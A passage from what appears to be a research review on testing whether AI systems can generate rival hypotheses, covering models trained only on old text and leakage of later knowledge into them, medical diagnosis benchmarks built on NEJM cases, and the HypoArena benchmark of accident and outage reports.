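A rival generator doesn't need to meet such a high standard. It succeeds if it lists "gravity is the curvature of space and time" third among five rivals and gives one prediction that Newton's theory doesn't make, even if it derives no field equations.

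The Einstein test is also too generous in one respect, because a system that may order new experiments can collect the decisive evidence itself. Its theory then rests on better evidence than anyone had at the cut-off date. A test of whether a rival was the strongest available in 1911 would have to exclude later evidence. The Einstein test also doesn't specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. A single pass would show that a system can succeed, but not how often it does.

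### Three models with early cut-offs

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project produced GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1900. This text predates both Max Planck's quantum hypothesis of December 1900 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, so either could serve as a target.

The largest of the three models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text up to the end of 1930. Levine and colleagues chose that date because American copyright on older works had expired. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the training text.

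Levine and colleagues propose testing talkie on inventions and discoveries made after 1930, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's paper on computing machines of 1936. Their published experiments set a more modest task. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model that saw a function for encoding a cipher wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

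*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. Most models become usable assistants by training on answers written by people or newer models, which can bring back the modern knowledge that the cut-off was meant to exclude. Luo and colleagues therefore allowed only answers that used words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "must". Talkie's training, by contrast, involved two modern models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging answers and Claude Opus 4.6 taking part in practice conversations. An earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in bulleted lists after this process.

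For the continental-drift replay, the cut-off matters more than size. Talkie's training text could include Wegener's theory and Holmes's convection currents, since both were in print by 1930, so it is unsuitable for the 1926 dossier. It would suit the 1963 dossier, because its text ends before anyone had proposed sea-floor spreading. TypewriterLM is the better candidate for 1926. Wegener first presented drift in 1912, but in German, and TypewriterLM's text is in English.

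### New text in old books

A cut-off date keeps out later knowledge only if each document's date is right for all of its text. Levine and colleagues list two ways this can fail: a modern document may carry a wrong date, and an old book may come in a modern edition, with an editor's introduction or footnotes that discuss later events. For example, a scan of an 1890 geology text could include a 1975 foreword that explains plate tectonics.

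Digitising old text can also introduce later knowledge into it. Older text-recognition software garbles words, and models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Newer software based on language models reads more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date periodicals. A journal's catalogue date can be the year the series began. A filter that relies on such a date keeps every volume of a journal founded before 1913, including those published long afterwards.

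This error is particularly harmful for a test of scientific hypotheses, because many leading journals are old. Vine and Matthews published their explanation of the magnetic strips in *Nature*, which first appeared in 1869. If a collection catalogued the whole run under that year, it would date their 1963 paper to 1869.

Filters catch some of this text. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list New Deal laws.

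### Checking for leaks with dated events

To look for leaks systematically, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They measured how surprising a model finds the description of each event:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

Surprise is measured in bits per byte, which is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability. For models trained on old text, average surprise rises around the cut-off and stays higher afterwards, while for a modern Llama model it stays roughly flat. This is good evidence that the cut-offs are broadly real, but an average over many events can't rule out a few leaks of later text into the training data.

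Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models what each event was and when it happened. They dropped events whose descriptions gave away a year and events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which also marked the answers, could not identify and date. This left 1,744 questions. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it adds true information to the description, even without the right year. The last column gives the untuned models' scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

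| Model | Cut-off | Events before cut-off recalled | Events after cut-off recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

The leak rates look tiny, but these models also fail to recall most of the events they were supposed to learn about. If a model recalls leaked events about as often as legitimate ones, then

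share of later events in the training text ≈ leak rate / recall rate before the cut-off

For TypewriterLM this gives 0.6 / 20.3, or about 3%, which is about 35 of the 1,168 later events. For talkie it gives 0.9 / 53.3, or about 1.7%. Talkie's training text may therefore be the cleaner of the two despite its higher leak rate, but the leak rates rest on only seven and nine answers. The true shares could also be larger, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than a famous old one and so is harder to recall. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 recalled none of the later events, but it recalled only 0.5% of the earlier ones, so this result is weak evidence that its training text is clean.

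A replay needs a narrower check for leaks about the target theory. Thirty-five leaked events scattered over a century may do no harm, but one leaked page on sea-floor spreading would ruin the 1963 test. Before showing the model any evidence, the tester could ask it about the target by name. The tester could also compare the probability the model assigns to a sentence stating the target with the probabilities it assigns to similar sentences stating theories that failed. An unusually high probability for the target would be a reason to search the training text.

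### A miss may only show that the model is weak

GPT-1900 scores no better than guessing in school science, so if it failed to find special relativity, nobody could conclude that the evidence of 1900 was insufficient or that language models can't invent theories.

Suppose a weak model would miss a discoverable rival 98% of the time and an undiscoverable one every time. A miss then multiplies the odds that the rival was discoverable by 0.98, which is almost no evidence. A hit would be very strong evidence, provided the model didn't see the answer in training. With a frontier model, misses are informative, but hits may be recall.

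Some of the weakness comes from the wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in nineteenth-century prose, changing "baking cookies" to baking biscuits at a hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A dossier for an old-text model should therefore use the language of the period. Even on the rewritten questions, Qwen3-4B scored 14 points higher than TypewriterLM, with little more than half as many parameters.

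Two further checks would help to interpret a miss. The tester could run the modern twin on the same dossier. If that model, which is the same size but has read about plate tectonics, can't name it either, the old-text model's failure probably reflects its size. The tester could also plant a simple rule in made-up data described in period language, as HypoBench does in modern English. If the old-text model can't find a rule with one condition, it couldn't be expected to find drift.

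Larger models would reduce the problem. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and estimated that they could gather over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be several years behind those people now use to generate rival hypotheses, and the supply of old text is finite.

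### Zahavy's objection and the replies to it

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that the obstacle is a kind of inference, not size. Zahavy follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in distinguishing three kinds. Deduction works out what a rule implies for a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. In Zahavy's view, language models do deduction and induction well but can't do abduction, at least in the form that produced general relativity.

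Zahavy argues by elimination. Induction needs errors to correct, and Newton's theory of gravity had almost none. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Deduction can't supply its own premises, and Einstein found his central one, that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable, by imagining what a falling observer would feel. A language model has no bodily experience to draw on, so Zahavy concludes that it can't arrive at such a premise, and he suggests giving AI systems simulated physical worlds to experiment in.

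But Zahavy also thinks that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's premises. Hassabis's version of the test uses a model trained on everything up to 1911, which would include Einstein's 1907 publication of the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A pass would therefore mainly show that the model can derive the theory from its premises, which Zahavy already finds plausible. To test the jump to those premises, the training text would have to stop before 1907.

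Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply with a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. By their account, classical theory implied that a hot body radiates infinite energy, and Planck escaped this by changing a mathematical assumption, without imagining any bodily sensation. But Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements and only then looked for assumptions that would produce it, so the data mattered more than Balani and Panda allow. Still, the case shows that a scientist can reach a revolutionary premise without anything like Einstein's falling observer.

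Balani and Panda summarise two other replies. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory. That route avoids the thought experiment, but it needs physics that didn't exist in 1915. Farmer argues that some discoveries come from recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, and that a system without a body could see this from a diagram. The equivalence principle may be one such discovery.

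Balani and Panda's own explanation is that a language model uses no more energy to compute a false answer than a true one, so it is under no pressure to abandon a bad rule. They cite an experiment in which a Llama model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar physics problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while the uncertainty in its choice of words hardly changed. This is a good reason to distrust the probabilities that a generator assigns to rival hypotheses, but it isn't evidence that the generator can't produce them. Balani and Panda also leave their theory untested.

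Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, take a milder position. Their table of physics discoveries lists examples of new predictions and new formulas by AI systems, but has a question mark for new mathematical frameworks. They think AI systems can't yet invent principles and that developers should try to build this skill.

Most strong rivals probably don't need a jump of this size. John Perry's objection to Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age used no new physics, and continental drift combined a simple idea about movement with evidence geologists already had. If Zahavy is right, a generator built on a language model will miss a few of the most important rivals in the history of science, but it could still find the strongest one in an ordinary dispute.

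### Taking out the telltale words

Rewording the problem takes far fewer resources than training a new model. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) did this with machine learning research problems in *AInstein*. A workshop abstract by Mishra and colleagues describes the aim as turning landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles without the field's terminology. The full study uses 1,214 papers accepted at the ICLR 2025 conference.

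A language model rewrites each paper's abstract as a problem statement that omits the solution. A solver sees only this statement and proposes a method, which it revises until the solver and a second model both accept it. A judge then decides whether the method would solve the problem and whether it matches the published one. The best combination of models succeeded on 74% of problems and matched the published method on 19%. Combinations with weaker solvers matched it on 6% to 8%.

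Mishra and colleagues see the gap between 74% and 19% as evidence of problem-solving instead of recall. It isn't strong evidence, because a solver can also recall a well-known method that differs from the published one. In one case, the published paper borrowed ideas from biological neurons to make a network's confidence more reliable, while both models proposed standard probabilistic methods. This counts as a success without a match, but it looks more like recall than invention.

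The matches don't show reasoning either. In one of them, the problem was to build an associative memory for hierarchical data, and both models proposed storing the data in hyperbolic space, a well-known way to represent hierarchies. The word "hierarchical" therefore gives much of the answer away, and the rewriting model can't remove that hint without changing the problem. Mishra and colleagues instruct the model to stay faithful to the problem and to avoid leaking the solution, but these aims conflict when the problem itself points to the solution.

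Rewording also can't remove what a model has read. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 1,214 papers may have been public before the models' training ended. They therefore had human experts compare solutions to problems from the 2026 conference, but the experts judged which solution was better, not whether the solutions matched. The matching rates come only from the 2025 papers, which the models may have read in training.

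For continental drift, a tester could replace the names of continents and fossils with letters. A model might still recognise the theory from two facing coastlines with the same extinct animals. The tester could measure how much recognition remains by running the model on both the reworded dossier and a reworded version of the altered one.

### An answer that nobody had published

A model has no access to an answer that exists only in a laboratory's notebooks. José Penadés and colleagues (2025) used such an answer in *AI mirrors experimental science* to test Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

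The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of bacterial DNA that spread with the help of viruses called phages. A phage particle consists of a capsid, the shell that holds the DNA, and usually a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Penadés and colleagues had found identical cf-PICIs in different species and wanted to know how they got there. Their experiments, not yet published, had shown that cf-PICIs leave the cell in capsids without tails. These capsids then pick up tails from phages of various species, and the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter.

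Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs spread by using the tails of diverse phages, which counts as a hit at k = 1 in a recall test.

Critics objected that earlier papers from the same group had supplied much of the answer, and they were largely right about the tails. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* (Alqurainy, Penadés and others, 2023) reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only tails from a phage. Anyone who knows this, and knows that tails determine which bacteria a phage can infect, needs only one more inference to propose that cf-PICIs use tails from several kinds of phage. The 2023 paper didn't propose this, or report that the capsids pick up tails outside the cell.

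This makes the test a weak measure of invention, but doesn't necessarily spoil it as a test of a rival generator. Such a generator is supposed to combine published findings into an explanation that nobody has put forward, and the 2023 paper was part of the evidence available at the time. Using that paper contaminates the test only if the paper states the target, so the tester should write down beforehand which parts of the target are already in print and score only the rest. Here the remaining parts would be the use of tails from different species and their attachment outside the cell. The top-ranked hypothesis clearly matches the first.

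The tester also needs a baseline. Biologists from other laboratories could read the 2023 paper and list their own five explanations. If most of them put diverse tails first, Co-Scientist's hit shows that it can match a competent reader. The hit is more impressive if few of them mention tails.

One case can't establish a success rate, and laboratories are more likely to publicise a striking match than a miss. In a fairer series of tests, laboratories would deposit their results with a third party before anyone ran the generator, and every case would be reported. Each case is usable for only a short time, because once the result is public, it could end up in training data.

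### What each control buys

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore later knowledge | Nothing reliably | Recall, and deliberate omission of the right answer | Almost none |
| Training only on old text | Recall of the answer, except through leaks | Whether a miss reflects the evidence or a weak model | A new model for each cut-off, far weaker than current ones |
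| Removing telltale terms | Recall prompted by a familiar name | Recognition of the problem from its structure | Some loss of useful detail in the evidence |
| Using an unpublished result | Recall of the finished answer | How much of the answer earlier papers supplied | A laboratory's cooperation, and a case that soon expires |

Training a small model on old text can be inexpensive. Underwood and colleagues put the computing cost of GPT-1914 at $1,440, but it has only 774 million parameters and its prose is often incoherent. For a generator built on a current frontier model, using unpublished results is the only control in the table that keeps the finished answer from the generator without replacing the model under test.

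## Medical diagnosis: ranked rivals checked against pathology

Medicine provides hundreds of test cases, whereas an unpublished laboratory result provides one at a time. Doctors often write down several explanations for a patient's symptoms before a biopsy, culture or genetic test shows which one was right. They usually order this list, called a differential diagnosis, from most to least likely. The first entry is the favoured hypothesis, and the others are its rivals.

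Researchers who test AI systems often take their cases from the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has published since 1923. In each case, an expert reads the patient's history and early test results without knowing the answer, works through the possible diagnoses (the differential) and commits to one. The article then gives the final diagnosis, which pathology normally confirms. The cases involve different patients and mostly different diseases, so 300 of them are far better evidence of a generator's recall than three dossiers on continental drift.

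### Google's study of 302 cases

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a Google language model tuned for medicine, on 302 of these cases from 2013 to 2023. AMIE read each patient's history and listed the ten most likely diagnoses. Two doctors from a group of twenty internal medicine doctors also worked on each case. Each doctor first listed three to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list with search engines and reference works, and the other did the same but could also question AMIE.

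| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Doctors, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |

AMIE alone did better than the doctors who could consult it. In interviews, doctors said they tended to stick to their first list of diagnoses, which would explain part of the difference.

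McDuff and colleagues matched lists to final diagnoses in two ways. A specialist who had the full published article marked where the correct diagnosis appeared in each list, and a second language model judged whether each entry matched the final diagnosis. The two methods agreed moderately well (kappa 0.63). The top-ten figure for AMIE apparently comes from the second model's matches. The specialists judged that AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis in 54% of cases. Long lists make false matches more likely. A matcher that wrongly accepts one incorrect diagnosis in 100 will find a match in about 10% of ten-item lists that don't contain the right answer.

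The specialists also rated each list as a whole against their own differential of five to ten diagnoses, which they had written beforehand. For comprehensiveness, 55% of AMIE's lists got the top rating, meaning they contained every reasonable candidate. For appropriateness, rated from 1 to 5, AMIE averaged 4.34 in the comparison with doctors, who averaged 3.74 unaided, 3.80 with search and 4.06 with AMIE.

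Comprehensiveness is a better measure of a rival generator than recall because it also counts strong rivals that turned out to be false. A list can include the final diagnosis and still omit two others that a careful doctor would have to exclude. But the reference pool here was a list written by one specialist who had access to the answer. Only one specialist rated each case, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. AMIE also had an advantage in comprehensiveness because it gave ten diagnoses, while the unaided doctors typically gave six.

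### One case, and the price of a long list

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, print two models' complete lists for an NEJM case from 2021. The final diagnosis was infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. OpenAI's o1-preview gave seven diagnoses:

1. Cutaneous anthrax
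2. Ulceroglandular tularemia
3. Erysipeloid infection (*Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*)
4. Necrotizing soft-tissue infection
5. *Staphylococcus aureus* infection
6. Cat-scratch disease
7. Tick-borne relapsing fever

The correct diagnosis, erysipeloid, is third, so this case counts as a miss for recall at 1 and 2 and as a hit for recall at 3 or more. If a doctor already favoured anthrax and asked only for rivals, erysipeloid would be second. The older GPT-4 gave nine diagnoses, none of them correct, so it scores 0 at every k. One of them was erysipelas, a streptococcal infection, which a careless matcher could confuse with erysipeloid and count as a hit.

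Over many cases, recall at k is a sum:

recall at k = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k

where q_j is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis first appears in position j. For AMIE, q₁ is 29.2%, and the other nine positions together add 29.9 points, or about 3.3 points each on average. Twenty extra guesses with a 1% chance each of being the answer would add another 20 points without making the top of the list any better.

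Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, show that a longer list of diagnoses is not necessarily better. On 75 cases from the same hospital, GPT-3.5 listed 30 diagnoses on average and GPT-4 about 15. GPT-3.5 put the correct diagnosis first in 20% of cases and GPT-4 in 22%. The correct diagnosis was in the top three in 24% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 42% for GPT-4, although neither difference was statistically significant. Extra entries may also be variations on one idea. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* tested Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 on 104 cases and found that the diagnoses on a list tended to come from the same body system, which was often not the system of the final diagnosis.

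One remedy is to charge for every diagnosis after the first:

net score = recall at k − c · (k − 1)

With a penalty of 0.02 for each diagnosis after the first, AMIE's ten-item lists score 0.591 − 0.18 = 0.411, compared with 0.292 for its first diagnosis alone. With a penalty of 0.05, they score only 0.141, so AMIE should list fewer diagnoses. For a rival generator, the penalty should reflect the resources needed to test a rival that turns out to be irrelevant.

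A cap on the number of diagnoses is simpler, because the tester doesn't have to decide how heavily to penalize a wasted experiment. In a test on 79 emergency-room patients, Brodeur and colleagues allowed models and doctors at most five diagnoses. McDuff and colleagues checked their result by cutting each of AMIE's lists to the length of the doctor's list for that case, and report that AMIE scored 59.4%, compared with 59.1% before the cut. Cutting a list can't add a correct diagnosis, so the small rise must come from a difference in runs or scoring. Still, the check suggests that AMIE's lead over the doctors didn't depend on its longer lists.

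### One diagnosis, no second guesses

Microsoft's benchmark sets the strictest cap, allowing only one diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 NEJM cases into consultations that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system asks questions and orders tests, each at a price, before giving a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file answers the questions and makes up plausible results for tests that the article doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and it needs at least a 4 to pass. A correct diagnosis accompanied by an unrelated one gets a 3, so "anthrax or erysipeloid" would fail.

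OpenAI's o3 model passed 78.6% of cases at an average cost of $7,850. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which runs o3 in several roles, passed 79.9% at about $2,400 in one configuration and 85.5% at $7,184 in another. Twenty-one doctors averaged 19.9% at $2,963. They were all generalists, so the comparison doesn't show how specialists would do. They also had no access to search engines or colleagues, and they saw only the 56 most recent cases.

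One role in MAI-DxO resembles a rival generator. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and "Dr. Challenger" looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. In one case, a hospital patient in alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's hypotheses included toxins available in the hospital from the first round, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795 after a question about hand sanitizer.

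Nori and colleagues credit both roles with making the system more likely to revise its diagnosis. None of the five variants they compare removes Dr. Challenger alone, so the role's contribution is unknown. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the rivals, so a system would get no credit for excellent second and third candidates if its first was wrong.

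### Scoring the whole differential

Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, reused Google's 302 cases and scored models against the whole differential in each article, plus the final diagnosis. They converted every diagnosis to a code in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, so that a program could match them. The median case had eight reference diagnoses. A model had five attempts and could list up to seven diagnoses in each.

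Recent open-weight models from the Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek families recovered 30% to 35% of the experts' pool of diagnoses at the standard settings. In a single attempt, only 20% to 26% of the models' diagnoses were in the pool. When Le Bronnec and Yokota showed the models their earlier lists and asked for substantively different but plausible ones, coverage fell in seven of eight configurations, by 7.9% on average, and the share of diagnoses in the pool dropped to between 9% and 15%.

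Some of those diagnoses may have been good, but this test gives no credit for valid diagnoses outside the pool. The models also had to find the codes themselves, so coding errors lowered their scores. A cap suits a rival generator better than a penalty for answers outside the reference pool, because the penalty would lower its score for finding a strong rival that the experts had missed.

Testers can also be too lenient when they score against an expert differential. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, another study of AMIE, reports top-k accuracy for 159 consultations in two ways, one requiring the true diagnosis and the other accepting a match with any item on an agreed differential. By the second standard, a generator that names the weakest item on the experts' list scores as well as one that names the strongest.

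Other tests suggest that diagnosing correctly and handling rival diagnoses well are partly separate skills. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), all 32 models scored lowest on differential reasoning, on average 23 percentage points below their diagnostic accuracy. *CaseScope* (2026) tested models on pathology images. The open models that were best at naming a diagnosis unprompted were no more consistent than the other open models at choosing between similar options. No open model gave the same answer across all ten orderings of the options in more than 21.8% of cases.

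*AI Consilium* (2026), the most recent benchmark on NEJM cases, compares eight models on 190 cases. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every component. But the scores cover whole second opinions, including treatment advice, so they don't measure recall at k. A language model calibrated against physicians' ratings on another 110 cases did the grading.

### When the prompt points to the wrong diagnosis

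A rival generator always starts from a hypothesis that someone already favours, so the tester needs to know whether starting from a wrong hypothesis makes the right answer harder to find. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) provides the largest measured effect. For each of 318 cases, the experimenters chose an incorrect diagnosis and inserted misleading evidence for it. Models became more confident in the wrong diagnosis and submitted it more often, and final accuracy fell by up to 26.7 percentage points.

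Not all of that fall is a reasoning error, since evidence for a diagnosis should raise its probability even when the evidence happens to mislead. *CLIMB* (2026) comes closer to isolating bias by using simulated patients who have two equally severe conditions at once. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came up first about twice as often as the other, although the prompt included an instruction not to stop at one. The order of the findings is not evidence of which conditions are present. However, both diagnoses are correct, so the experiment shows that the model stops looking too early, not that it persists in a false diagnosis.

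Evidence from ordinary questions points to the same conclusion but does not measure recall. Physicians who reviewed answers for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a user's question assumed a diagnosis, such as lymphoma, models discussed that diagnosis without first asking about other symptoms.

Including a devil's advocate in a group of AI agents may improve diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* cites an earlier experiment in which such groups raised accuracy from 0% to 76% on difficult cases. Because accuracy started at 0%, the experiment could not test whether a devil's advocate also argues groups out of correct diagnoses. A fair trial would include patients whose first diagnosis was right.

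None of these experiments simply adds a colleague's wrong guess to a case and measures how far recall at k falls. The emergency-room records that Brodeur and colleagues used would suit such a test because they include a presumptive diagnosis from triage. The tester could run the generator on each record with that diagnosis, without it, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in its place. The last version is necessary because adding any kind of text can change a model's diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* compared cases containing repeated evidence with the same cases containing irrelevant text instead. Neither addition gave new information, but a model's next diagnosis differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

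### Cases chosen because they have an answer

NEJM's editors choose cases that are difficult, instructive and solved. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the patients in these cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms.

The journal's selection of cases also favours surprising answers, as a selection of famous scientific disputes does. Suppose that, given a patient's early findings, a common infection has a probability of 0.6 and a rare one 0.1. A good generator ranks the common infection first, but if the journal publishes only the patients who turn out to have the rare one, the generator will score zero at k = 1 on these cases.

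The emergency-room test provides a check on less selected patients, a random sample of 79 people admitted to general medicine or intensive care. With only the triage notes, OpenAI's o1 listed the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced doctors. By admission, o1 reached 79.7% and the doctors 75.9% and 68.4%. The ground truth is weaker here because two physicians decided the correct diagnoses by reviewing the records, and the same two graded the lists.

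NEJM articles also contain more evidence than a doctor has at the start of a case. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) presented 377 cases in stages. After the first stage, o3 included the correct diagnosis in its list of ten in 27% of cases. By the fifth stage, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points.

Published cases may be in a model's training data, but the available comparisons show no large effect. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis for 79.8% of cases published before its training cut-off and 73.5% of those published after it (p = 0.59). The percentages imply only 34 later cases, so the data are compatible with anything from a 23-point drop to a 10-point rise. McDuff and colleagues found that AMIE's top-ten accuracy was 55.4% on cases with no overlap with its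 training text, against 59.1% on the full set. Nori and colleagues held back their 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' cut-offs, and found comparable results. These checks cover models from 2025 or earlier. The same articles are more likely to be in the training data of later models, so each of those models needs to be tested on a new set of cases.

The prompt can also contain the answer. Buckley and colleagues gave their system, CaBot, referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. It named the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 cases. It did so for only eight of the 26 letters that didn't mention the diagnosis, which implies that it did so for 38 of the 46 letters that did. Some of the difference may be because those 46 cases were easier, since their doctors presumably had some reason to suspect the right diagnosis.

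Only 26 of the same 72 patients had a diagnosis from a full evaluation, and CaBot named it in half of those cases. For the other 46, the reference was a specialist team's leading suggestion after reading the records, and CaBot agreed with it 72% of the time. Agreement was higher for these less certain diagnoses, perhaps because CaBot and the specialists were reasoning from similar documents.

The largest difference between diagnosis and new science is that medicine has a catalogue of known diseases. Le Bronnec and Yokota found a code for 2,179 of the 2,190 terms in the published differentials. A generator that has learned the catalogue must still retrieve the right entry and rank it well, which is hard, but someone else has already formed the hypothesis. Covid-19 pneumonia, one of the answers in Microsoft's benchmark, was in no catalogue at the start of 2019. A model whose training ended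 then could get that case right only by proposing that an unknown virus was responsible. A test set of diseases that doctors had not yet named at a model's training cut-off would be small, but it would match the work of a rival generator much more closely.

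## HypoArena: rival causes of accidents and outages, judged in pairs

Accident investigators have no list of known causes as complete as medicine's list of diseases. They build each explanation from the facts of the case, such as which breaker opened first. But their reports usually end with an official cause, so they are useful for testing a hypothesis generator. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned 988 finished documents, including accident reports, into a benchmark called HypoArena. A language model reads the facts of a case, without the conclusion, and proposes hypotheses worth investigating.

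| Domain | Cases | Source documents | Date limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | 244 | Journal articles | July 2025 to April 2026 |
| Machine learning | 218 | Conference submissions | ICLR 2026 |
| Social science | 163 | Journal articles | 2025 to 2026 |
| Financial analysis | 114 | Quarterly company filings, with analysts' reports | 2025 to 2026 |
| IT operations | 146 | Public reports on outages (post-mortems) | None |
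| Safety investigation | 103 | Reports by two US agencies, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Released in 2025 or later |

The date limits are meant to keep the answers out of the models' training data. Zhong and colleagues set no limit for outages because they think each outage's details are too unusual to appear word for word in that data. But many of the post-mortems come from widely used public collections, and a model can reproduce an explanation without having memorized its wording.

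### Taking the conclusion out of a report

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draft the record. GPT-5.4 reads the finished document and writes an account of the facts. For an accident, it keeps the timeline, instrument readings, operators' actions, maintenance history and physical evidence. It removes the official cause, the agency's recommendations and phrases such as "contributed to". For a scientific paper, it also searches for earlier literature and writes a survey that ends at an unresolved question.
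2. Check the record. A second agent compares the draft with the source and sends it back with a list of problems if it gives away the answer or contains too little to support a hypothesis.
3. Write the reference. GPT-5.4 uses the finished document to write hypotheses and supporting evidence, which stay hidden from the models under test. There is one hypothesis for each scientific case and about four for each of the others.
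4. Check the reference in the same way.

Each draft goes through three checks. The leakage check tests whether the record reveals a hidden hypothesis. The faithfulness check tests whether the source document supports that hypothesis, to keep GPT-5.4 from inventing one. The supportability check tests whether the evidence attached to the hypothesis is enough to ground it. A draft that fails goes back for revision until it passes or reaches a fixed limit on rounds. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many drafts reached that limit without passing.

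Experts also audited 20 cases each from biomedicine, finance and social science. They checked whether the record was informative, whether it allowed other plausible hypotheses, whether the reference captured the document's main claims, and whether the evidence was sound. Overall, 92% of the cases passed all four checks (80% in biomedicine, 95% in social science and 100% in finance). The audit included no accidents or outages. It also didn't directly check whether the record revealed the answer, and a record that allows several hypotheses can still point strongly to one.

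### The Dali

The NTSB report on the container ship Dali meets the benchmark's date limit and can be used to illustrate how the procedure would work, although it may not be among the 103 cases. The ship lost power while leaving Baltimore in March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six road workers died.

The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the accident to a loose signal wire. A label around the wire had kept it from going fully into its terminal block. When the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker opened and cut power to the low-voltage system, which ran the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pump. The engine then shut down automatically. The crew restored power after 58 seconds, but it failed again because the pump supplying fuel to the generators hadn't restarted.

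A rebuilt record would include the times, the breaker's opening, the pump arrangement and two blackouts in port the day before. The benchmark's rules require keeping physical evidence and removing the cause, but describing how a label held a wire out of its terminal block would nearly state the official cause, even without causal language. Without the wire, a hypothesis generator could suggest a fault in the breaker's control circuit but couldn't tell which part had failed.

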